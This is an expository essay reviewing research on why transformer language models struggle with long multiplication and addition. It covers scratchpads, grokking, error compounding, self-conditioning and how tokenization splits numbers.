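No product in the multiplication data had more than six digits, but the product of a four-digit number and a three-digit number usually has seven. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned never to write a seventh digit, which would make most of its answers wrong whatever else it had learned. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because about 17 percent of such products have only six digits, and if the test problems were an even sample, the model must have failed on most of those too.

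Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication problems with full scratchpads. The largest training problems multiplied a three-digit number by a two-digit number. Accuracy was between 92 and 100 percent on problems up to that size, but much lower on larger ones, including problems with two three-digit numbers, which need just one more row of working.

This is better evidence against a general procedure than the direct-answer result. The model could write down every intermediate value, so a shortage of layers is a much less plausible explanation. It had also been trained on every kind of step that the longer problem required, but not on continuing a scratchpad past the usual number of rows, with digits at positions where none had appeared in training. Someone who understood the method could handle that change, but a network might have learned the individual steps well and tied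 them to particular positions in the text. Such a network would lack a general procedure, but it would not necessarily be retrieving worked answers from its training data.

Number formatting is another possible cause, since GPT-3's tokenizer can put several digits in one token. To test this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, a smaller and older model, with each digit as its own token, but the problem with longer numbers remained.

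### Training long after the scores stop rising

Networks sometimes fit their training examples but start to get new ones right only after much more training, which is called *grokking*. The three-layer transformer that Guo and colleagues trained on two-hop reasoning improved in a similarly sudden way, so GPT-3 may also have needed more training.

Dziri and colleagues therefore continued training on multiplication for 420,000 steps (updates of the network's weights) with questions and answers, and for 30,000 steps with questions and scratchpads. Both runs continued long after accuracy on familiar sizes stopped rising, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve in either.

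"Faith and Fate" speculates that multiplication may be too difficult for grokking to occur easily, because harder tasks impede the network from forming a well-organized internal representation. It adds that even if still longer training worked, it would be an inefficient way to teach a model to multiply.

The null result is real but limited, because training stopped at 420,000 steps and the network could still have changed later. The scratchpad run, which had the better chance of producing a general procedure, was 14 times shorter in steps. The test was also stricter than the original grokking experiments. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of operations and tested them on the missing entries, which were no longer than the training entries. Dziri and colleagues tested for success on longer problems, so a network could grok three-digit multiplication in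 the original sense and still fail their test on four digits.

### Are transformers inherently limited?

*Faith and Fate* presents these results as evidence about transformers in general, but with varying confidence. In their summary, Dziri and colleagues write that generating text one token after another "poses an inherent challenge" that step-by-step solutions cannot resolve. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they write that transformers "may have fundamental weaknesses" in tasks that need many dependent steps. They support the broader claim with both the experiments and a mathematical argument about how errors grow with problem size.

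The experiments alone show only that GPT-3, fine-tuned in the standard way on these three tasks and up to these sizes, did not learn to solve larger problems. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was prompted but never fine-tuned, so its results do not show what it could have learned from the same training.

Dziri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that their budget, computing resources and limited access to the largest models kept them from training longer and on more data. They invite groups with more resources to try.

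Later work on multiplication shows that the training method matters a great deal. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps. At first the model writes out all the partial products. Training then deletes a few tokens from the beginning of the working, and the model has to produce the rest, and the answer, without them. After enough rounds, no working is left and the model answers directly. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, with and without written steps:

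| Training of GPT-2 Small | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The result in the last row can't come from stored answers, because the model trained on 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. The failure in the first row can't come from a lack of layers, because the same network, with the same number of layers, succeeded after different training.

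An earlier method had a similar effect on a larger version of GPT-2. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Medium to imitate the internal states of a model that writes out its steps. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers without writing steps rose from 2 to 96 percent. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 89.9 percent on the same task by training on 50 million examples in order of difficulty, so a model can also reach high accuracy without special supervision on the steps.

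Researchers disagree about why ordinary training does so badly. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers all stayed below 1 percent accuracy on four-digit factors with standard training because they settled on a solution that was only locally best. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the failure to the standard recipe, in which a transformer learns by gradient descent to predict one token after another, because this does not push the network to connect digits that are far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to the text format instead. It argues that if the products of single digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and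 a network with 321 parameters is enough.

None of this overturns the main finding of *Faith and Fate*. Deng and colleagues tested each model on factors of the same length as in its training, and GPT-3 had also done well on lengths it had been trained on. Deng's results show that a transformer can learn to multiply long numbers, even without writing out intermediate steps, but not that it will multiply numbers longer than those it was trained on.

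The best early evidence on that question came from addition. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues attached extra information to each digit about its position in the number. Quanta Magazine reports that a model trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers with 98 percent accuracy, compared with about 3 percent without the extra information. So at least some failures on longer problems come from how a model tracks positions, not from a general inability of transformers to extend a procedure. But Alexis Gallagher of Answer.AI points out in a 2024 discussion of *Faith and Fate* that the same changes helped multiplication much less. He takes this difference as a reason to doubt that a single explanation covers both tasks.

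Binghui Peng and his colleagues proved mathematically that a transformer with one layer cannot reliably combine two facts if it has too few parameters relative to the number of possible questions. In December 2024, Peng and others extended the result to transformers with several layers, for certain harder compositional tasks. Peng told Quanta that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that one can then make the problems larger still.

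Quanta presents these proofs and the experiments by Dziri and colleagues together as signs of a hard limit, but they point to different kinds of limit. The proofs concern what a network of a given size can compute, however it is trained. Haotian Ye and his colleagues proved that a network can compute more when it writes out intermediate steps, although Ye cautions that the proof does not guarantee that a model will learn to use this added ability in training.

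GPT-3 failed on multiplication problems well below the limit of what a network of its size could compute. It could not multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one after 1.8 million examples, while the much smaller GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. The cause must therefore lie in what GPT-3 learned from its examples.

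## What computation graphs show about how the answers were reached

GPT-3's failures on larger problems show that it had not learned a method that extends to those problems, but not what it had learned instead. Dziri and colleagues think it mostly matched subgraphs, reproducing stretches of computation from its training. Dziri told Quanta Magazine that the model was "mimicking something that it has seen." To support this view, the researchers checked which digits were right in products that were wrong overall, how often the steps behind an answer had occurred in training, and what kinds of mistakes the written steps contained.

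### Digits that need little of the calculation

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors. If the factors are 10*a* + *b* and 10*c* + *d*, where *b* and *d* are the last digits, the product is

100*ac* + 10(*ad* + *bc*) + *bd*.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, because all the other partial products are multiples of 10. For example, 347 × 86 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. A model that has learned the one-digit multiplication table can therefore get that digit right without computing the rest of the product.

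Dziri and colleagues use *relative information gain* to find other outputs of this kind. For an output digit *Y* and a set of input digits *X*, it is

RelativeIG(*Y*, *X*) = (H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*).

H(*Y*) is the entropy of *Y*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniformly random decimal digit has about 3.3. H(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after learning *X*. The gain is 0 if *X* doesn't help predict *Y* and 1 if *X* determines *Y*.

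The last digit of a product has an entropy of about 3.03 bits, slightly below the maximum because some digits are more common than others (27 of the 100 pairs of last digits give a 0, and only 4 give a 1). Knowing the last digit of one factor reduces this to 2.36 bits on average, a gain of 0.22 as a fraction of the original entropy. Knowing both last digits leaves no uncertainty, so the gain is 1. For the first digit of the product, the first digits of the two factors give a gain of 0.79. Dziri and colleagues list no pair of input digits with a gain above 0.01 for the middle digits of longer products.

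These figures describe multiplication itself. They imply that a model relying on surface regularities should get the ends of a product right and the middle wrong. GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 followed this pattern with and without scratchpads, getting the first and last digits, the size of the answer and the number of trailing zeros right much more often than the whole product. In the dynamic-programming task, the first three numbers in a list almost determine whether the solution includes the first one (a gain of about 0.97), and that entry was among the easiest for the models to get right.

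But long multiplication with occasional slips would produce a similar pattern, because the middle columns require the most steps. When both factors have five digits, one single-digit product goes into the units column and five go into the ten-thousands column, along with carries. A slip is therefore more likely to cause an error in the middle of the answer than at either end.

The error rate on the middle digits is better evidence. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on up to 64,800 multiplication problems with factors of three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95 percent on the first and last digits but fell to about 10 percent in the middle, which is no better than guessing. A small, constant rate of slips can't explain that. If the models got 5 percent of single-digit multiplications wrong and made no other errors,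 the fifth digit from the right, which depends on 15 of them, should still have been right at least 46 percent of the time. The models were probably not doing long multiplication.

The shortcuts also differ between models. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral-7B without fine-tuning, giving them two solved examples. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit 0.13, while Mistral gave them 0.99 and 0.22. Relative information gain would suggest that the last digit should be easier, since two input digits determine it completely but determine the first digit only partly.

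Gambardella and colleagues think the models find the first digit by rounding. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which starts with the right digit. This doesn't always work, because the first digit can depend on every digit of the factors. For instance, 316 × 316 is 99,856, but 317 × 317 is 100,489. After five digits of 232,064, the Llama models' most probable continuation was to end the answer, so part of their difficulty with the last digit was getting the product's length right.

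A model that rounds is applying a rule of thumb, not reproducing a piece of long multiplication from its training. The evidence from individual digits therefore counts against the models using a general procedure, but it doesn't favor subgraph matching in particular. In a summary of their work, Dziri and colleagues say that shortcuts aren't bad in themselves, since people use them too, but that models seem unable to tell when a shortcut is safe, as people can.

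### Steps that occurred in training

The main evidence for subgraph matching is a count of how often the model's steps occurred in its training data. The *full computation* of a value is the part of the graph that contains the value and everything used to compute it, back to the input digits. For 7 × 49, the full computation of the carry 6 contains 7, 9, 63 and 6, which occurs whenever a 7 multiplies a number ending in 9, as in 7 × 19. The full computation of 34 also includes the 4 and the 28, so it occurs only when a 7 multiplies a number ending in 49, as in 7 × 149. Values deeper in the graph generally have rarer full computations.

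Dziri and colleagues built a graph from the steps that the model wrote for each test problem. For every value in the graph, they counted how often the full computation that produced it occurred in the training graphs. At low depths, the average count was significantly higher for problems with right final answers than for those with wrong ones, in both multiplication and dynamic programming. At large depths, both averages approached zero because the test problems were not in the training data. They conclude that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the right answers.

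The way they counted matches would produce some of this difference by itself. They used the graph the model wrote, including its mistakes, but the training graphs contain no mistakes. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 56, neither that value nor any later value that depends on it can match anything in training. Wrong answers usually follow from at least one such mistake, so they would have fewer matches even if the model had learned the general procedure and made only one mistake. Counting matches on the correct graph for each problem would remove this effect.

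A model that used the same procedure on every problem could still be more accurate on problems made of familiar steps, because it may make fewer errors on steps it has practiced more. Most people are similarly surer of 5 × 5 than of 7 × 8. Problem size could also contribute to the correlation, since small problems tend to contain computations that are more common and to have fewer steps where an error can occur. Comparing values at the same depth only partly corrects for this, because values at one depth can come from problems of different sizes.

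Changing the training data would be a more direct test. Karmim and colleagues did this for two-step questions by adding statements about some people and not others. For multiplication, an experimenter could remove every problem that contains 7 × 49 as a row and test the model on problems that need that row. If the model relied on having seen the whole row in training, it should do much worse on those problems than on similar ones, whereas the removal should not affect a model that uses a general procedure. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to the models' internal activity, they could establish only a correlation between what a model writes and the text before it.

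### Mistakes in the written steps

Dziri and colleagues also compared each value in the model's working with the correct graph. They call a value *fully correct* if it and everything it depends on are right and follow from correct calculations. A *local error* is a wrong calculation from correct values. A *propagation error* is a correct calculation from at least one wrong value. A *restoration error* is a wrong calculation that nevertheless gives the correct value. This invented attempt at 7 × 49 contains all four categories:

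| Step | Correct value | Model's value | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 56 | Local error |
| Last digit of that product | 3 | 6 | Propagation error |
| Carry from that product | 6 | 5 | Propagation error |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | Fully correct |
| Add the carry | 34 | 33 | Propagation error |
| Write the sum in front of the last digit | 343 | 343 | Restoration error |

The last step is a restoration error because writing 33 in front of 6 should give 336.

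Dziri and colleagues analyzed GPT-4 prompted with scratchpads and GPT-3 fine-tuned on them. Nearly all values in the early layers of the graphs were fully correct, but that share fell sharply toward zero in later layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. The researchers infer that the models can perform single steps, perhaps because they memorized them, but fail to combine several steps correctly.

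That inference is weak, because a single slip can cause many propagation errors. In the table, one wrong product causes three. By definition, the model performs the step correctly in a propagation error, but uses a wrong value it wrote earlier. A system that follows the procedure and occasionally slips would behave this way. A model that copied long stretches from memory would be more likely to write values that don't follow from its earlier mistake.

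Restoration errors were common in the dynamic-programming and puzzle tasks, and they are harder to explain as slips. Dziri and colleagues take them as a sign of memorization. But many values in those tasks have only a few possibilities, so a wrong calculation can give the right value by luck. In dynamic programming, each entry of the output is one of two numbers, showing whether the solution takes or skips an item, so a random choice would be right half the time.

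The most striking result concerns products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the training data. Of the correct answers, 82.3 percent had at least one error in the written steps. If the model had got these answers by carrying out those steps, most of the errors should have made the final answer wrong. Many of the answers therefore probably came at least partly from something other than the written steps.

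Dziri and colleagues suggest that the original training text contained many products without their working, so the model could have recalled the answers. But there are 810,000 products of this size, and the model could have reached some answers it hadn't seen by computing them without writing out the steps, or by using rules of thumb to correct its working. Some of the errors may also have been harmless, because Dziri and colleagues count any written value that isn't in the correct graph as wrong, even if it comes from an unnecessary extra step. Even so, the result is good evidence that a correct scratchpad answer doesn't show that the model followed the scratchpad.

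### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues support their second hypothesis, that small errors compound, with a mathematical argument. It starts from the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance of completing *n* independent steps without an error, where ε is the chance of an error at each step. A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step completes 100 steps without an error about 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004 percent of the time.

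Some procedures apply the same operation repeatedly, with each step using the previous result. Let *s*ₙ be the probability that the result is correct after *n* steps. The previous result may be correct and the next step may succeed, which has probability (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁. Or the previous result may be wrong and the next step may happen to produce the correct value anyway. If the chance of such a recovery is at most *c*, then

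*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − *c*)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*.

Starting from *s*₁ = 1 − ε and applying this repeatedly gives

*s*ₙ ≤ *c*/(*c* + ε) + (1 − ε − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − ε − *c*/(*c* + ε)).

The second term shrinks exponentially, so the upper bound on success approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). *Faith and Fate* at one point describes the probability of failure as decreasing exponentially, but its proof shows that the probability of success decays.

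The limit depends on how *c* compares with ε. Suppose ε is 1 percent and the model always recovers with probability exactly *c*. If *c* is 0.1 percent, the success rate falls toward 9 percent. If *c* is 10 percent, it levels off at about 91 percent. Dziri and colleagues expect *c* to be much smaller than ε because a wrong calculation can usually give many different values, only one of which is correct.

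They note that the result holds for any system that performs the steps well but imperfectly, including a person working by hand. The argument makes no assumption about training data or about whether the system learned a general procedure, so it doesn't support the pattern-matching hypothesis.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps a model can take before its success rate falls to *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this number as about ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is the model's accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50 percent, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. Under these assumptions, any imperfect model eventually fails as problems get longer, but a small improvement in accuracy can let it solve much longer ones. The University of Waterloo reported an improvement from four digits to nine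 between GPT-4o and o1. This raises the number of single-digit multiplications from 16 to 81, so an error rate one fifth as high would be enough to account for the improvement.

### Testing the assumptions

The simple formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. None of these assumptions holds in general for language models.

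*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the first two assumptions on repetitive tasks. Accuracy did not follow the independent-error formula, because earlier steps affected the error rate at later ones. The effect was modest in most cases, with fitted accumulation factors between 1.003 and 1.10 (a factor of 1 would mean independent errors).

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the sequences by turn 15. The first turn mostly tests the lookup, because the model only adds a number to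 zero. However, they also found that models were much more accurate at lookups alone, and at additions alone, than at the combined task.

They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell over time. To find out why, they rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from next-token training, which teaches a model to continue a text in a way that is consistent with what came before. Larger models without reasoning training also showed it.

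Gambardella and colleagues found something similar within a single product. They gave the models all the correct digits except the last, which shouldn't help, because the last digit doesn't depend on the others. But when both factors had five digits, Llama 2-13B's average probability for the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 and Mistral's rose from 0.22 to 0.55, which occasional slips in an otherwise correct calculation would not explain.

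The effects of earlier errors can build up quickly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which the error rate at step *t* is roughly *q*(1 + *k*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the error rate after correct steps and *k* is the effect of earlier errors. If *q* is 1 percent and *k* is 0.05, the error rate reaches about 11 percent by step 50. The formula is meant to give intuition, and these values of *q* and *k* don't come from data.

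Other evidence suggests that the simple formula is too pessimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens in ordinary text are critical, and that context makes the rest easy to predict. If 9 tokens in a 100-token text each have a 1 percent error rate and the others have none, the whole text is right about 91 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if every token had that error rate. They present this as a synthesis of other studies and have not fitted it to a single benchmark. It also applies less well to arithmetic, where almost every digit is critical.

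Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on how researchers score its output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that one wrong token makes the output a failure when it must match the correct text exactly. Under a looser standard, an error matters only if the model can no longer reach an acceptable answer. A model that gives a product directly must match it exactly, but one that writes out its steps can correct a mistake before answering, if only the final answer counts.

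Self-correction of this kind increases *c*. A model that checks its work may recover often, which can bring the limit *c*/(*c* + ε) close to 1, whereas Dziri and colleagues treat recovery as an accident. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in earlier turns did not affect reasoning models. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn before its success rate fell below half. With a constant error rate and no recovery, that would require at most about one error per 3,000 steps. Arbuzov and colleagues also point to *self-consistency*, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. It raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Voting helps when a model's mistakes vary between attempts, as random slips would, but does little if the model keeps making the same mistake.

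### Can slips explain the collapse?

Sinha and colleagues argue that failures on longer versions of simple tasks come from mistakes in execution rather than an inability to reason. Their running-total task shows that models can fail this way, since they were given both the plan and the numbers. The measured accuracies can help show whether such mistakes also explain the multiplication results.

GPT-4's direct answers got worse between three and four digits faster than a constant error rate predicts. The table extends that comparison to five digits, to ChatGPT and to answers with written steps. The predictions treat the single-digit multiplications as equally difficult and independent steps, so 59 percent accuracy at three digits becomes 0.59^(25/9), or 23 percent, at five. The three-digit figures come from Dziri and colleagues, and the others come from Deng and colleagues, who used a different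 prompt:

| Model | Starting accuracy | Four digits: predicted / measured | Five digits: predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answers | 59% (three digits) | 39% / 4% | 23% / 0% |
| ChatGPT, direct answers | 55% (three digits) | 35% / 2% | 19% / 0% |
| GPT-4, written steps | 77% (four digits) | – | 66% / 44% |
| ChatGPT, written steps | 43% (four digits) | – | 27% / 4.5% |

All the predictions are too high. At a constant error rate per step, a four-digit problem would need about six times as many steps as a three-digit one to lower the accuracy of GPT-4's direct answers from 59 to 4 percent. With the school method, it needs fewer than twice as many.

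Random sampling is not the main cause either. Dziri and colleagues sampled tokens with some randomness, while Deng and colleagues always took the most probable token. GPT-4 got 4 percent of the four-digit problems right in both cases.

Self-conditioning can't explain the shortfall on its own, because it starts only after the first mistake, and in multiplication without self-correction that mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. The error rate must therefore also rise while all the earlier steps are still correct. Sinha and colleagues found some evidence of this, since accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start even when they replaced the whole history with correct answers.

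But the shortfall does not show that the models lacked a general procedure. When GPT-4 answered directly, it had to keep track of partial results inside the network and may have run out of layers. The University of Chicago says standard training fails on multiplication because models don't learn to store and retrieve partial results.

A similar problem remained when the models wrote out their steps. In the examples that Deng and colleagues put in the prompt, each line gives the product of a multi-digit number and a single digit, such as 6 × 5,646 = 33,876, and then adds it to the running total. The model still has to do several single-digit multiplications and carries on every line without writing them out. Five-digit numbers require more lines and more of this unwritten work on each line. If we treat each line as one step, GPT-4's error rate rose from about 6 percent per line with four-digit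 numbers to 15 percent with five-digit numbers. The extra work per line could account for some or all of that increase.

The abrupt failure of fine-tuned GPT-3 is harder to explain as slips, because its error rate per multiplication would have had to jump from almost zero to about 28 percent just beyond the sizes in its training data. The model could have been combining remembered pieces of computation, or it could have learned a method that worked only for familiar lengths. The subgraph counts can't distinguish these possibilities, because in both cases the model would do best on problems similar to those in its training data.

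## How numbers are split into tokens, and errors in long addition

Longer numbers take more steps to add, and they also take up more tokens. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has one token for every string of one, two or three digits, so it keeps 347 whole but splits 3478 into 347 and 8. The token 347 stands for 347 in the first number and 3,470 in the second, and the model has to infer its value from the tokens that follow.

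### Cutting from the left and from the right

Older tokenizers split numbers less regularly. The usual method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. As a result, GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others. Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts* how developers later imposed rules. Llama 2 and Mistral read every digit as its own token, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a number into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

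Starting from the left causes trouble in addition. Here is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 with the cuts made from each end:

| Cuts start from | First addend | Second addend | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| The right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Suppose a model adds 8,302,080 and 3,529,456. With cuts from the right, each chunk of the sum depends on the two chunks in the same position, plus any carry: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. With cuts from the left, the first chunk of each addend starts at the millions, but the first chunk of the sum starts at the ten-millions. Adding 830, 352 and the carry gives 1,183, so the model has to write 118 and keep the 3 for the start of the next chunk, where it joins two digits that come from 208 and 945.

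The problem arises only when the sum has more digits than the addends. In 4302080 + 3529456 = 7831536, all three numbers have seven digits, so splitting them into groups of three from the left gives 430 · 208 · 0, 352 · 945 · 6 and 783 · 153 · 6, which line up.

### The comma experiment

Singh and Strouse could send OpenAI's models only text, not tokens, so they used commas to control where numbers were split. No token contains both a digit and a comma, so the tokenizer splits 8,302,080 into groups of up to three digits, counted from the right. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

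GPT-3.5 did about as well when a space, a period, a dollar sign or a number sign replaced the comma. People rarely write numbers in forms like 8#302#080, so the familiarity of commas probably doesn't explain why they helped. Singh and Strouse also tested whether separators help by adding tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. In one test they placed the separators where they would fall if the digits were grouped from the left, and in another they added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought accuracy close to the level with commas.

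They then ran 1,300 problems with controlled lengths on GPT-3.5. When the sum was no longer than the longer addend, the model missed only 56 of 900 problems without commas. The addends had different lengths in two thirds of those 900, so their chunks did not line up, but this evidently did little harm. When the sum was longer than both addends, accuracy fell to 8.25 percent. Every wrong answer of the right length had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. That fourth digit, the 3 in the example above, belongs with the addends' first chunks but starts the sum's second chunk. The number of carries in a problem made no clear difference.

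Singh and Strouse think such a regular pattern points to some underlying algorithm rather than fuzzy matching to similar problems. The pattern does count against stored answers and random slips, but the algorithm can't have been long addition, which treats the fourth digit like any other. GPT-3.5 got that digit right in under 9 percent of these problems, while a random digit would be right 10 percent of the time. It seems to have had a method that worked for most positions but no usable method for the fourth digit.

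Nearly all the other errors, with or without commas, were off by one, almost always in the last digit of a chunk. A missed or extra carry from the next chunk would produce this error. So GPT-3.5 was probably adding whole chunks and sometimes getting the carry between them wrong.

When the solved examples showed each problem being rewritten with commas before the answer, GPT-3.5 did almost as well as when the problems already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model could therefore add the commas and then do the addition, but it didn't do both without writing out the reformatted problem.

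Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, especially in its June 2023 version, and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models can better overcome a bad format, but this depends on Turbo being smaller than GPT-4, and OpenAI has not published the sizes.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, got a similar result without separators by using an open model, whose tokens they could choose directly. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 36.5 percent when the numbers were split from the left, as usual, and 70.2 percent when they were split from the right. The model had never seen plain ten-digit numbers split from the right in training. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model does best on input most like its training text, although numbers with commas would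 have given it practice with the same chunks.

Some developers have changed their tokenizers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one that splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models tokenize each digit separately, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for up to three digits.

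### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Newer models still make mistakes when adding long enough numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They gave each model 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told it to write only the sum of each pair. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, since it usually wrote a short program to do the addition.

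Two kinds of error account for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, which would happen with a random answer about 0.002 percent of the time.

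In a *close carry error*, the first wrong digit is off by one because of a borderline column to its right. The model either carries when that column adds up to 9, as in answering 39 to 10 + 19, or doesn't carry when it adds up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

The misalignments depend on the tokenizer. GPT-5 splits numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter chunk at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all rose and fell with a period of three digits. Gemini and Gemma, which appear to read single digits, did not show this pattern. The most common shift was also one token long, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models.

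This differs somewhat from the effect that Singh and Strouse found. When two numbers of equal length have a sum one digit longer, splitting from the left misaligns the sum with them, whatever their length, so that problem alone would not favor lengths that are multiples of three. Single-digit tokens don't solve the newer problem, since models that used them made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep track of digit positions, as long as the tokens are all the same length.

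A misaligned answer shows that the model can add. It correctly added the digits it had wrongly paired, including the carries, for at least six digits of the answer, and the numbers were long and random, so they were almost certainly not in its training data. The model failed to carry out the procedure because it didn't match the digits that belong together. A person adding two 60-digit numbers without lined paper might make the same mistake.

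The results for close carries are harder to interpret. Bie and colleagues took problems with 15 borderline columns, which typically have about 75 digits, and assumed that a model fails at each such column with the same probability, independently of the others. This gives the formula for accumulating slips, applied only to the borderline columns. They chose the probability to match each model's overall error rate, so the test was whether the first errors fell where the formula predicts. They often did, most closely for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last borderline column.

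An independent error rate therefore works fairly well here, although it fails badly for GPT-4's multiplication. But the errors differ from those that long addition would produce, and look more like random errors in a good estimate. Someone who adds from right to left knows each carry before moving on, so a column that adds up to 10 is no harder than one that adds up to 13. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to settle each carry before it has written the digits that determine it. Two digits that add up to 9 produce a carry only if another carry arrives from the right, and a model that uses too few of the columns further right can only guess. About half the borderline columns in random sums add up to 9.

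Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, identify next-token training as a possible cause of addition errors. It rewards the model only for the token it is about to write. If that token is a digit that depends on a carry from later digits, the model has to work out the carry, but nothing directly rewards it for doing so reliably. They leave open whether this explains the errors of large models.

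### Does the explanation extend to multiplication?

Singh and Strouse tested only addition, but the tokenizer may also have contributed to GPT-4's failures at multiplication. Without written steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply when factors grew from three digits to four and no longer fit into one token. The extra calculation steps, the extra tokens or both could have caused this drop. With written steps, accuracy also dropped between four and five digits, although a factor of either size takes two tokens.

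Splitting numbers into tokens at better places should also help less with multiplication than with addition. If the tokens line up, a model can do long multiplication on three-digit chunks instead of single digits, but it then needs a multiplication table with a million entries instead of a hundred.

Models that use one token per digit also fail at multiplication. Llama 2 and Mistral had trouble with the last digit of long products, and the GPT2-XL model that Dziri and colleagues trained with single-digit tokens failed at multiplication too.

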